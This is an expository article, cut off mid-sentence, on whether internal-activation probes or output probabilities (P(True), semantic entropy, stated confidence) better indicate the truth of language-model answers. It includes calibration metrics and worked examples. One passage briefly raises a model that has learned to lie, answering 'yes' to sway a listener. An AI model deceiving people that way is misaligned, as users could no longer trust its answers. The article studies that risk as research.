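# Probing model internals versus output probabilities for the truth of generated text

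## Tokens, activations and degrees of belief

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for each word that could come next. A program can produce a whole answer by repeatedly picking one of these words and adding it to the text. Some of these answers are false, and the probabilities don't directly indicate which, because they measure how likely each word is to come next. Researchers have therefore looked for a better signal in the intermediate numbers that the network computes before its probabilities. They train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to estimate from these numbers whether the text is true.

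Suppose someone asks a model "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" and it answers "Charles Darwin." The probability that the model writes exactly these words in response to the question is different from the probability that they are true. The model might just as well have written "The author was Charles Darwin", so the first probability may be well below 1 while the second is almost 1. The first can also be higher than the second. If thousands of web pages in the training data repeat the false story that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, the model may repeat it with probability 0.9 when asked about the view from the Moon.

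### From text to token probabilities

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a *token*, the unit that a language model predicts, as a word or part of a word. In English, most tokens are roughly words. Words in other languages split into more tokens. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has twelve words and 27 tokens.

A language model computes next-token probabilities from a text in a *forward pass*. It first replaces each token with an index number, then replaces each index number with an *embedding*, a vector (a list of, for instance, 768 or 1,024 numbers) learned in training. These vectors then go through a stack of layers. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the number of layers as 12 to 96 or more.

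Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs a vector of the same length for each. First, an *attention* step adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of information from that token and the ones before it. The weights are larger for tokens that the network has learned are relevant to the current one. Then a feedforward step runs each vector separately through a small network and adds the result to that vector. Since both steps only add to the vector, people often picture one running vector per token, the *residual stream*, which accumulates the contributions of all the layers.

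The vectors that the layers output are called *activations*, or hidden states in many papers. They change with the input text, unlike the network's *weights*, the numbers that are learned in training and stay fixed afterward.

Attention in these models draws on earlier tokens but never on later ones, so an activation in the middle of a text can only reflect the text up to that point. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road because it was too tired. At the word "it", the network has not yet received "tired", and "it" could still refer to the road, as it would if the sentence ended in "too wide".

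After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector of the most recent token by a large matrix, and out comes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. The *softmax* function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of a vocabulary of $K$ tokens into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The $p_i$ are all positive and sum to 1. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the logits after the question about *The Origin of Species* are 4 for "Charles", 2 for "The" and 1 for "Alfred". The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

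The program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. This is called *sampling*. If it picks "Charles", it appends that token to the text and runs the network again. This time "Darwin" gets a high probability, say 0.98. The loop continues until the program picks a special token that ends the response. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the *sequence probability*, the chance of generating exactly this wording. Here it is 0.84 × 0.98, or about 0.82, leaving out the token that ends the response.

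Users can change a model's output probabilities by adjusting the *temperature*, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the probability of "Charles" in the example falls from 0.84 to 0.63, although Darwin's authorship is no less certain.

### Where a probe reads

A probe takes its input from the middle of this computation. Researchers run the question and the finished answer through the network, record the activation at one layer and one token, and pass that vector to the classifier. The last token is a natural choice because only its activation can draw on the whole answer. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) recorded activations from LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, at layer 15, over the punctuation mark that ends the statement.

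The network computes the probability of each token in the answer from the text before it, using the softmax after the final layer. It computed the probability of "Darwin", for example, when the text still ended in "Charles". At the full stop, it produces another set of next-token probabilities, but these are for whatever might follow the answer, such as the first word of another sentence. To get a next-token probability that bears on truth, one has to add a question about whether the answer is correct and look at the probability of the token "True", which researchers call P(True).

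A company that sells access to a model can choose to share token probabilities with customers, but reading activations requires a copy of the network. Outside researchers therefore mostly probe models with published weights.

Two stages of training matter for both numbers. A *base model* is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A *post-trained model* is a base model that has been trained further, typically on instructions paired with good responses, human preferences between responses, and problems whose answers a program can check.

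### Credences and what they are about

When a person holds the second of the two numbers, philosophers call it a *credence*. Jackson's *The Cognitive Science of Credence* describes credences as something like levels of confidence, which philosophers represent as values from 0 to 1. Jackson's credence in going to the gym later that day is about 0.8, and in the sun rising tomorrow about 0.9999.

An older tradition defined credence through bets. Your credence in a claim is $n$ if you would buy or sell, at a price of $n$, a bet that returns 1 when the claim is true and nothing when it is false. Jackson recounts a counterexample to this definition, in which a Zen monk is quite sure which mountain stands before him but has no preferences, and so no interest in any bet. Many philosophers now treat credence as a state of confidence in its own right and betting as a rough way to measure it. Bets are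 still useful for thinking about a classifier's output. If the number is to serve as a credence, someone who bought many such bets at the classifier's prices should break even in the long run.

A credence is about a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. On the standard view, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which the sentence is true. A proposition is therefore not a string of words. *Structured Propositions*, in the same encyclopedia, gives the example of a German speaker and an English speaker who share no sentence but both believe that the earth is round. One sentence can also express many propositions: "I'm hungry" is about whoever says it, so it may be true when one person says it and false when another does.

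*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) points out that token probabilities differ from degrees of belief, or credences, in two ways. They apply to tokens, which are usually too small to be true or false, and they measure how likely a token is to appear next in a text, not how strongly anyone believes something. On the standard view of credences, called probabilism, a rational credence of 0.7 in a claim also requires a credence of 0.3 in its negation. Next-token prediction doesn't enforce this constraint, so a model's probabilities of writing a sentence and of writing the same sentence with "not" in it need not sum to any particular number.

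A probe partly shares this problem. Its input comes from one particular string, so its output could change when the wording changes but the proposition does not. That would make the output less useful to someone who wants to know whether Darwin wrote the book. This holds even if the objects of belief are sentences, as some philosophers argue on the ground that a person can accept a claim but fail to recognize a logically equivalent one. Calling a probe's output a credence treats it as a number about the proposition, and whether that is justified depends on the evidence.

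A classifier's probability may not be the model's own credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish measuring a model's own confidence from extracting probabilities that happen to be well calibrated. They think it at least plausible that language models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. A classifier can be useful whether or not its probabilities are the model's credences.

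### Ranking and calibration

To compare such scores, researchers need a set of answers that people have already labeled true or false, and a way to evaluate the scores against those labels. They mostly check whether a score ranks true answers above false ones and whether it is calibrated as a probability, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are true.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures the ranking. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. With $n_T$ true answers, $n_F$ false ones and scores $s$,

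$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_T\, n_F} \sum_{i \text{ true}} \; \sum_{j \text{ false}} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores enters the formula, so the scores need not be probabilities at all. Raw logits would do.

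Calibration is the match between stated probability and frequency. Keeling and Street put it this way: of the propositions to which a calibrated model assigns 80%, 80% are true. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. One sorts the $N$ answers into bins by their score, for example ten bins of width 0.1, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of answers in it that are true:

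$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \, \left| \text{share true in } b - \text{mean score in } b \right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and 0 is the best possible result. The *Brier score* does without bins. It is the average squared distance between the score $p_i$ and the truth $y_i$, which is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

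Lower Brier scores are better, and always stating a probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. The Brier score also rewards honest estimates. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being true and one states $p$, the expected penalty is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so the expected penalty is smallest at $p = q$ and higher for any other stated probability.

The table applies all three measures to six invented answers, with three invented scores.

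| Answer | True? | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | yes | 0.99 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| The chemical symbol for iron is Fe | yes | 0.98 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| Jane Austen wrote *Emma* | yes | 0.97 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| The longest river in Africa is the Congo | no | 0.96 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| The first person on the Moon was Buzz Aldrin | no | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| The square root of 81 is 8 | no | 0.94 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
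| **AUROC** | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| **ECE (bins of 0.1)** | | 0.465 | 0 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.452 | 0.25 | 0.222 |

Score A ranks every true answer above every false one, but its values are very poor as probabilities. All six answers fall in the top bin, with a mean score of 0.965, and only half of them are true. Its Brier score is worse than that of Score B, which gives every answer 0.5. Score B is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish true answers from false ones. Score C is also calibrated (two of the three answers at 2/3 are true, and one of the three at 1/3) and carries some information, though it ranks the false answer about the Congo above the true one about Jane Austen.

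Score A is much easier to repair than Score B. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching A's values without reordering them leaves its AUROC unchanged. A rule that maps values above 0.965 to nearly 1 and values below it to nearly 0 would make A almost perfect on all three measures. Finding that rule requires some answers already known to be true or false. No rule can make B separate true answers from false ones, because B gives every answer the same value.

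ECE also has a weakness of its own, because it depends on the choice of bins. Suppose every true answer in the table gets a score of 0, every false one gets a 1, and all six fall in a single bin from 0 to 1. The mean score is 0.5 and half the answers are true, so the ECE is 0 even though every score is wrong. With narrower bins, the same scores get an ECE of 1, the worst possible.

Calibration can also fail when the share of true answers changes. Suppose Score C is applied to a harder set of questions, where only one answer in ten is true, and still gives 2/3 to two thirds of the true answers and one third of the false ones. The AUROC stays at 0.67, but only about 18% of the answers that score 2/3 are now true.

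## What output probabilities say about a text

### The probability of one wording

For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, the sequence probability is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Sequence probability is the product of the words' probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so it can only fall as the answer gets longer. Keeling and Street calculate that 50 words with a probability of 0.8 each have a sequence probability of about 0.000014. A correct three-sentence explanation will therefore usually have a far lower sequence probability than a wrong one-word answer.

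To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often average the log probabilities of the tokens. Exponentiating this average gives the length-normalized probability,

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For the 50 words it is 0.8. Its reciprocal, here 1.25, is the *perplexity*, and many papers report that instead.

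In the example about *The Origin of Species*, the answer "Charles Darwin" had a sequence probability of 0.82. Its length-normalized probability is 0.91. Suppose the model instead starts with "The", which had a probability of 0.11, and completes the answer as "The author was Charles Darwin", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.97 and 0.99 for the later words. This answer has a sequence probability of 0.048 and a length-normalized probability of 0.54. Normalizing narrows the gap, but the two answers still get very different scores even though they make the same claim.

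Averaging can also hide a low probability on the one word that matters. If a name in a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.04 and every other token has 0.99, the length-normalized probability is still 0.84. An unlikely name lowers the score very little if enough predictable words surround it.

In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) compared scores with and without length normalization on multiple-choice questions. They used the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and took the highest-scoring option as its answer. Length normalization raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where the options are continuations of a passage. It lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 67.0% on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions.

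### Adding up the phrasings

Length isn't the only reason why a true answer can get a low sequence probability. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, so different ways of saying the same thing take probability from each other. Holtzman and colleagues call this *surface-form competition*. One of their examples is the question "What is the most populous nation in North America?" Here are some invented probabilities for a model's answers to it:

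| Answer | Sequence probability |
|---|---|
| The United States | 0.22 |
| United States | 0.17 |
| The USA | 0.12 |
| The US | 0.09 |
| Mexico | 0.30 |
| All other answers | 0.10 |

The most probable single answer is "Mexico", which is false. The true answer loses because the model divides its probability among four phrasings. Adding these up gives 0.60 for the United States, twice the figure for Mexico. In general, the probability that the model gives an answer with the meaning $m$ is

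$$P(m \mid x) = \sum_{y \text{ means } m} P(y \mid x)$$

Holtzman and colleagues report this effect in GPT-3, which ranks "USA" above "Canada" as an answer to this question but ranks "Canada" higher when the option reads "U.S. of A." instead of "USA".

"Surface Form Competition" proposes a remedy that doesn't require a list of phrasings. It divides the probability of an option after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". One example asks what a human should use to submerge himself in water. The sensible option is "Whirlpool bath", and another option is "Puddle". If "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0005 after the question and 0.000005 after the generic phrase, while "Puddle" has 0.002 and 0.0002, the ratios are 100 and 10, so "Whirlpool bath" now ranks higher. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, this score raised GPT-3's accuracy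 from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag it did worse than the plain sequence probability, with 53.5% against 57.6%. The ratio measures how much the question raises the probability of a phrase, which needn't match how likely the phrase is to be true.

To check that competition between phrasings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the task on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. They scored the same sentence after each of the two options, so neither option could lose because of its own wording. All the scoring methods then did well.

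*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which competition between phrasings can't change which option ranks first. The total probability of all strings outside the list of options must be smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if a prompt shows two options and the model gives them 0.60 and 0.35, only 0.05 is left for other strings, which is less than the gap of 0.25. The problem is therefore worst for questions that the model answers in its own words.

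Outside of multiple choice, adding up the phrasings exactly is impossible, because there are far too many. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, estimates the sums by sampling. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, describe its steps. One samples several answers to the same question and uses another model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, to group answers with the same meaning. If a share $\hat p_m$ of the answers falls into group $m$, the entropy is

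$$H = -\sum_m \hat p_m \log \hat p_m$$

Suppose ten samples from the table contain six answers that name the United States, three that say "Mexico" and one that says "Canada". The six answers use four wordings, two of which appear twice. Treating every wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.70. Grouping the answers by meaning gives 0.90, because different names for the United States no longer count as disagreement. The lowest possible value is 0, when all the answers mean the same thing.

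Semantic entropy is calculated for a whole question, so it can't be used to rank two answers to the same question. One could instead rank them by the share of samples that agree with each answer, here about 0.6 and 0.3. These shares are rough with only ten samples, and the 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.15. Entropy is also 0 when a model gives the same false answer ten times.

Grouping answers by meaning can be difficult. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) ask which group should contain the answer "probably heads", and note that a longer answer may describe several events at once. A group's total probability may also need adjusting before it can be used as the probability that the answer is true. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) gives the example of a patient for whom "urgent review" and "immediate escalation"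 mean the same thing. The phrases have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under a reworded prompt with the same facts. The total is 0.60 both times, but Dixon doesn't treat this as the probability that the patient's case is urgent. A further rule, fitted to cases where the right probability is known, might change it to 0.51.

### Text, answers and events

Even an exact sum over phrasings is only the chance that the model will express a certain meaning. Wagner and Abend argue that there is no general reason for this to equal the chance that the meaning is true. They use the example of a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time, and a model has to complete a sentence about the result of a toss. There are three different things that its probability for "heads" could aim at:

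- *What people write.* Coins in stories and textbooks may come up heads more often than real ones. If people write "heads" in 75% of such sentences, a perfect model of text should give it 0.75.
- *The best response.* Someone who has to call the toss, and wants to be right, should always say "heads". Saying it with probability $q$ makes the call correct with probability $0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$, which is highest at $q = 1$. Saying "heads" 60% of the time would be right in only 52% of tosses.
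- *What happens.* The event itself has a probability of 0.60.

A probability of 0.60 for "heads" would be correct about the coin, but it would be wrong as a model of text and a poor strategy for calling tosses. According to Wagner and Abend, when the writer hasn't seen the toss, the probability of the word "heads" would match the coin's probability of landing heads if the writer believed the right probability and said "heads" exactly that often. A writer who has seen the result only needs to report it faithfully every time.

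There is good evidence that texts misreport frequencies. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased toward describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention the color of a yellow one. They also cite experiments in which models favored heads even when the prompt said that the coin was fair. Even so, if people write true things about a subject more often than false ones, a higher text probability is evidence of truth.

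Their claim about the best response depends on how developers train a model. Post-training often rewards single answers, and the highest expected reward comes from always giving the best one. In practice, as Wagner and Abend note, developers subtract a penalty for moving too far from the base model's probabilities. With a standard form of this penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model, multiplied by a weight $\beta$), the best probabilities satisfy

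$$\frac{P(\text{heads})}{P(\text{tails})} = \frac{P_{\text{base}}(\text{heads})}{P_{\text{base}}(\text{tails})}\; e^{(r_{\text{heads}} - r_{\text{tails}})/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the expected reward. If a correct call earns 1, the expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. Starting from the base model's 0.75, a weight of 1 leads to a probability of 0.79 for "heads", and a weight of 0.1 leads to 0.96. Neither value says much about the coin, and the difference between them comes entirely from a training setting.

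Researchers often find that post-trained models put more probability on their answers than the share of correct answers would justify. Wagner and Abend see this as evidence for their view and call it a category error to treat it as a failure of calibration. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a model that had learned many common falsehoods would show the same pattern. The size of the mismatch on any particular question also doesn't follow from their argument. If the question is what the capital of France is, "Paris" has a probability near 1 of being what people write, what a model should answer and what is true. These three probabilities differ on questions with uncertain answers, which are the questions for which a user most needs a credence.

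### A text's probability as a fact about speakers

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, describe more precisely what a perfect model of text would learn. They represent everything a speaker believes as a complete description of the world, $w$. If $p(w)$ is the share of speakers who hold those beliefs, and $p(z \mid w)$ is the chance that such a speaker produces the text $z$, then

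$$p(z) = \sum_w p(w)\, p(z \mid w)$$

They illustrate this with the words "We swung our swords", spoken by a legendary Viking. Someone with the Viking's beliefs is more likely to produce this text than someone reviewing a coffee maker online, and its overall probability, $p(z)$, is an average over all possible speakers. Merrill and colleagues use a different symbol for the probability that the text is true. The actual state of the world doesn't appear in the formula for $p(z)$ and can affect it only through what people believe and choose to say.

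Wagner and Abend imagine a model that says the earth is flat or round in proportion to public opinion, using percentages based on a 2022 survey of American adults. It would say "flat" in 10% of conversations. That rate might describe the population correctly, but 0.10 would be an absurd credence in a flat earth.

Merrill and colleagues prove that text probabilities can reveal whether one sentence entails another, assuming speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Under this assumption, a sentence $x$ entails a sentence $y$ exactly when $p(xy) = p(xx)$, meaning that a speaker who has just said $x$ is as likely to continue with $y$ as to repeat $x$. For example, let $x$ be "John has at least two cats" and $y$ be "John has at least one cat". Everyone who believes $x$ also believes $y$, so the two continuations are equally likely. If $y$ were "John has exactly two cats", people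 who think he has three could say $x$ but never $y$, so $p(xy)$ would be lower than $p(xx)$.

Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random, and they rarely repeat themselves. Merrill and colleagues therefore prove a similar result for speakers who try to be informative and brief. They estimate that testing it on counts of real sentences would take about $10^{10}$ sentences for pairs of four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about $10^{17}$ for pairs of ten-word sentences. Even a perfect test would only establish that one sentence follows from another, so someone who wants to know whether John has any cats would still have to find out whether the speakers are right.

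### Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this changes what the probability of the answer means. By the time the model reaches the answer, its own reasoning has usually stated the conclusion, so the answer tokens merely repeat it. They can have a probability near 1 even if the reasoning is wrong. To get the probability of an answer $y$ given only the question, one has to average over all the chains $r$ that the model might have written:

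$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$$

Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning chains conclude that a train arrives at 4:10 and 40% that it arrives at 4:20. After each chain, the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to that chain's conclusion and 0.01 to the other time. Someone who samples a single chain will therefore see 0.99 for whichever time it reaches. Averaged over all chains, the probability of 4:10 is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60.

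Welch and colleagues studied this effect in models that answer questions about images. In one of their examples, a model reasons to an answer of 3 inches when the correct answer is 2. Its probability for "3 inches" rises sharply as the reasoning settles on that number, and ends up higher than when the model answers without reasoning. Across four sets of questions, reasoning often made the models more accurate but made the probabilities of the answer tokens worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The ranking worsened more in a model specially trained to reason than in one prompted to reason.

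The share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one remained a reliable signal in these experiments. Each sampled answer comes with its own chain, so this share approximates the average over chains. The experiments covered only open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters that take images as input, where a chain can settle on an answer even though the picture is unclear. The basic mechanism doesn't depend on images, so text-only models should show it too, though the size of the effect may differ.

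Computing the average without sampling is impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ possible chains of ten tokens. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) reduces the problem by keeping at most ten important tokens from the reasoning, considering only alternatives with a probability above 0.01, and changing one token at a time. This explores small variations on a single chain, so it could easily miss a completely different approach that leads to another answer.

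*PiCSAR* (2025) instead chooses among sampled chains by the score $\log P(r \mid x) + \log P(y \mid x, r)$, the joint log probability of the chain and answer. The chain's term can easily dominate because the chain has many more tokens than the answer. A 200-token chain with a probability of 0.9 per token contributes about −21, while an answer with a probability of 0.99 contributes −0.01. The score as written therefore strongly favors short chains. That may help for a reason unrelated to confidence, because several studies have found that a reasoning model's shorter chains are more often correct. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined a related method that discards chains with low token probabilities, and concluded that much of what the method detects in the chains studied is their length.

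Changes in the probability during the reasoning can also help indicate whether an answer is right. *Learning When to Sample* (2026) computes a length-normalized probability for each answer option after every sentence of a reasoning chain. A separate classifier uses this sequence and features of the wording to estimate how likely the answer is to be right, and the program samples more chains only when the estimate is low.

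### Asking about a finished answer

All of these scores come from the model's probabilities of producing an answer. One can also show the model a finished answer and ask whether it is correct. The table gives three ways to do this. In the formulas, $p$ is a token probability, $z$ is a logit, and $c$ is a percentage the model writes.

| Score | Typical question after the answer | Formula | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
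| P(True) | "Is this answer true or false?" | $p_{\text{True}}$, or $\frac{p_{\text{True}}}{p_{\text{True}} + p_{\text{False}}}$ | One pass over the question, answer and prompt |
| Logit margin | "Is the above answer correct? Answer YES or NO." | $z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$ | The same single pass |
| Stated confidence | "How confident are you, from 0% to 100%?" | $c/100$, or its average over several replies | A few generated tokens per reply |

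Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used a version that first shows the model six worked examples. They divide the probability of "true" by the total for "true" and "false", so the probability that the model gives to other replies doesn't affect the score. This can change which of two answers scores higher. If one answer gets 0.60 for "true" and 0.10 for "false", and another gets 0.70 and 0.25, the second has the higher raw probability of "true", but after the division the first scores 0.86 and the second 0.74.

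The logit margin is closely related to this normalized probability. Substituting the softmax formula for the two probabilities gives

$$\frac{p_{\text{YES}}}{p_{\text{YES}} + p_{\text{NO}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}})}}$$

Logits of 5 for YES and 3 for NO have a margin of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 for YES. The probability always rises with the margin, so for the same prompt and tokens both scores rank answers identically and have the same AUROC. The margin is convenient when the model is nearly certain, because margins of 20 and 25 both round to a probability of 1.00. Someone with only the token probabilities can compute the margin as $\log p_{\text{YES}} - \log p_{\text{NO}}$. If a general tendency to say yes added the same amount to every margin, the ranking wouldn't change, but all the probabilities would be too high.

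The model's verdict can depend on more than the claim. When Haller and colleagues added typos, changed the word order and translated statements, P(True) became less reliable for separating true statements from false ones. If an answer comes with a chain of reasoning that supports it, the model's commitment to the answer, which inflates the answer's probability, might also affect the verdict. Welch and colleagues found mixed results for a similar yes-or-no score when the models reasoned.

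Stated confidence requires no access to probabilities, so it also works with models whose developers share only the text. The reply may be a number or a phrase like "fairly sure", which the user has to convert into a number. As Keeling and Street point out, a single reply is a random sample from the replies the model could have given. Suppose a model says 90% half the time, 95% in three cases out of ten and 70% in the other two. The average is 87.5%, but a user who asks only once has a one in five chance of getting 70%. Averaging several replies reduces this variation. The distribution of replies still depends on the temperature and on whether the program leaves out unlikely tokens when it samples. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the usual setting in training, with no tokens left out.

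Wagner and Abend favor having a model state its probabilities, because this removes the conflict between answering well and reporting uncertainty. Someone who believes that a coin lands heads 60% of the time should always call heads, but should say "60%" when asked for the probability. This advantage depends on the model having a sensible estimate to report. Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but cite evidence that token probabilities do worse. Dixon adds that a printed number may partly reflect habits of rounding or following instructions. In his experiments, probabilities he derived from the model's phrases did better than its printed numbers. Both accounts may be right, because he first fitted the phrase probabilities to cases with known answers.

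### The probability of "yes" as a credence

Some philosophers go further and propose that the probability of a "yes" can define a model's credence. Hofweber and colleagues start with the probability that the model continues with "yes" after the question "Is it the case that $p$?", where $p$ is any claim.

This number is too low if the model might also agree by saying "yeah" or "indeed", so they add the probabilities of all the ways to agree and call the sum $as(p)$. The model might also decline to answer, which says nothing about how strongly it believes the claim. They therefore compute a similar sum $ds(p)$ for all the ways to disagree, and leave everything else out:

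$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.50 to "yes", 0.10 to other ways of agreeing, 0.15 to "no", 0.05 to other ways of disagreeing and 0.20 to replies that avoid the question. The total probability of agreeing, $as(p)$, is 0.60. The credence is this total divided by the 0.80 probability of either agreeing or disagreeing, which is 0.75. A suggested approximation for practical use counts only "yes" and "no", which gives 0.50/0.65, or about 0.77.

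They leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that it is" so that one can check whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credences. That check would be circular if the expressions helped to define the credences.

The credences in a claim and its negation still needn't sum to 1. A model could have a credence of 0.75 that Darwin wrote the book and 0.40 that he didn't. Hofweber and colleagues regard this as a possible failure of rationality in the model rather than an objection to their definition, since people's degrees of belief can be inconsistent too. That position is reasonable, but if the two questions give incompatible numbers, a user who wants to know whether Darwin wrote the book has no reason to prefer one over the other.

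They also accept that their account covers only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers. A model that has learned to lie might answer "yes" to influence what the listener thinks. Detecting that would require a way to identify the model's beliefs apart from the text it produces. They doubt that one exists, though researchers who train probes on activations often hope to find one.

Keeling and Street object that it is unclear how to infer credences from token probabilities. Hofweber and colleagues offer a link between the two, since the question names a proposition and "yes" affirms it. But they provide no evidence that this link tracks a state that existed inside the model before anyone asked the question.

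The argument about the coin implies that a model trained to give correct answers should say "yes" with a probability near 1 whenever it considers a claim more likely than not. A real credence of 0.75 would then show up as a number near 1. P(True) has the same problem, even though it uses a question about the answer. This is particularly awkward for Hofweber and colleagues, who argue that a base model's internal states aren't beliefs, since their function is to predict text, but that training for truthfulness could turn them into beliefs. Training for correct answers also pushes the probability of "yes" toward 0 or 1, so this method may be least accurate for the models with the best claim to have credences.

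### What to compare a probe with

Despite these objections, P(True) and the logit margin can be useful scores, because a score with extreme values can still rank answers well. Both are much fairer baselines for a probe than the sequence probability.

Unlike the sequence probability, a probe uses the finished text and is trained on labeled answers. If the probe ranks answers better than the sequence probability does, that might be only because it has access to the finished text. P(True) and the logit margin are also computed from a pass over the finished text, so comparing the probe with them rules out that explanation.

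The logit margin even has the same form as a linear probe. After a rescaling step, the network computes each logit by multiplying the last token's vector $h$ by a vector of weights $u$ for the token in question, which gives

$$z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}} = (u_{\text{YES}} - u_{\text{NO}}) \cdot h$$

The output score is a weighted sum of activations at the final layer, with weights the model learned in order to predict text. A probe's weights are learned from answers labeled true or false, and researchers can also pick the layer that works best. For a fair comparison, they should tune the output score too, for example by using some of the same labeled answers to choose the wording of the question and the examples in the prompt.

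## How a classifier turns activations into a credence

Building a probe requires texts labeled true or false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, made 6,084 labeled sentences on six topics, mostly from tables of facts. For example, a table of the elements gives the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and replacing the 1 with 34, from another row, makes it false. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, instead labeled the model's own answers. They asked it questions with known answers, such as the capital of Connecticut, and marked each reply 1 if it matched the known answer and 0 if it didn't.

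The rest of the procedure is much the same for both kinds of text:

1. Run each text through the language model, whose weights stay fixed, and save the activation $h$ at one layer and one token.
2. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from $h$, leaving some of the texts out.
3. Repeat this for several layers, and keep the layer that does best on the texts left out.
4. For a new text, save the activation at the same layer and token and put it through the classifier.

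Choosing the best of 32 layers slightly inflates its score on the texts used to choose it, so a fair test needs a separate set of texts. Related texts also have to stay in the same set. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested probes on two datasets of questions about company filings, one of which had 1,138 questions from 278 documents. Splitting the questions at random put questions about the same document in both the training and test sets, which raised AUROC by up to 0.03.

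### A probe with three weights

The most common classifier is *logistic regression*. It multiplies the activation by a vector of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the fitted probe has $w = (1.2, -0.8, 0.5)$ and $b = -0.3$, and the activation at the end of "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*? Charles Darwin." is $(0.9, -0.4, 0.6)$. Then

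$$w \cdot h + b = 1.08 + 0.32 + 0.30 - 0.30 = 1.40$$

and $\sigma(1.40)$ is about 0.80. If the answer is "Alfred Wallace" and the activation is $(0.1, 0.7, -0.2)$, the sum is −0.84 and the output is 0.30. The two outputs add up to 1.10, even though the book had only one author. The probe scores each text separately, and nothing in the procedure makes its outputs for rival answers consistent.

Fitting the probe means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimize the *cross-entropy* over the $N$ training texts, where $y_i$ is the label of text $i$ and $p_i$ the output for it:

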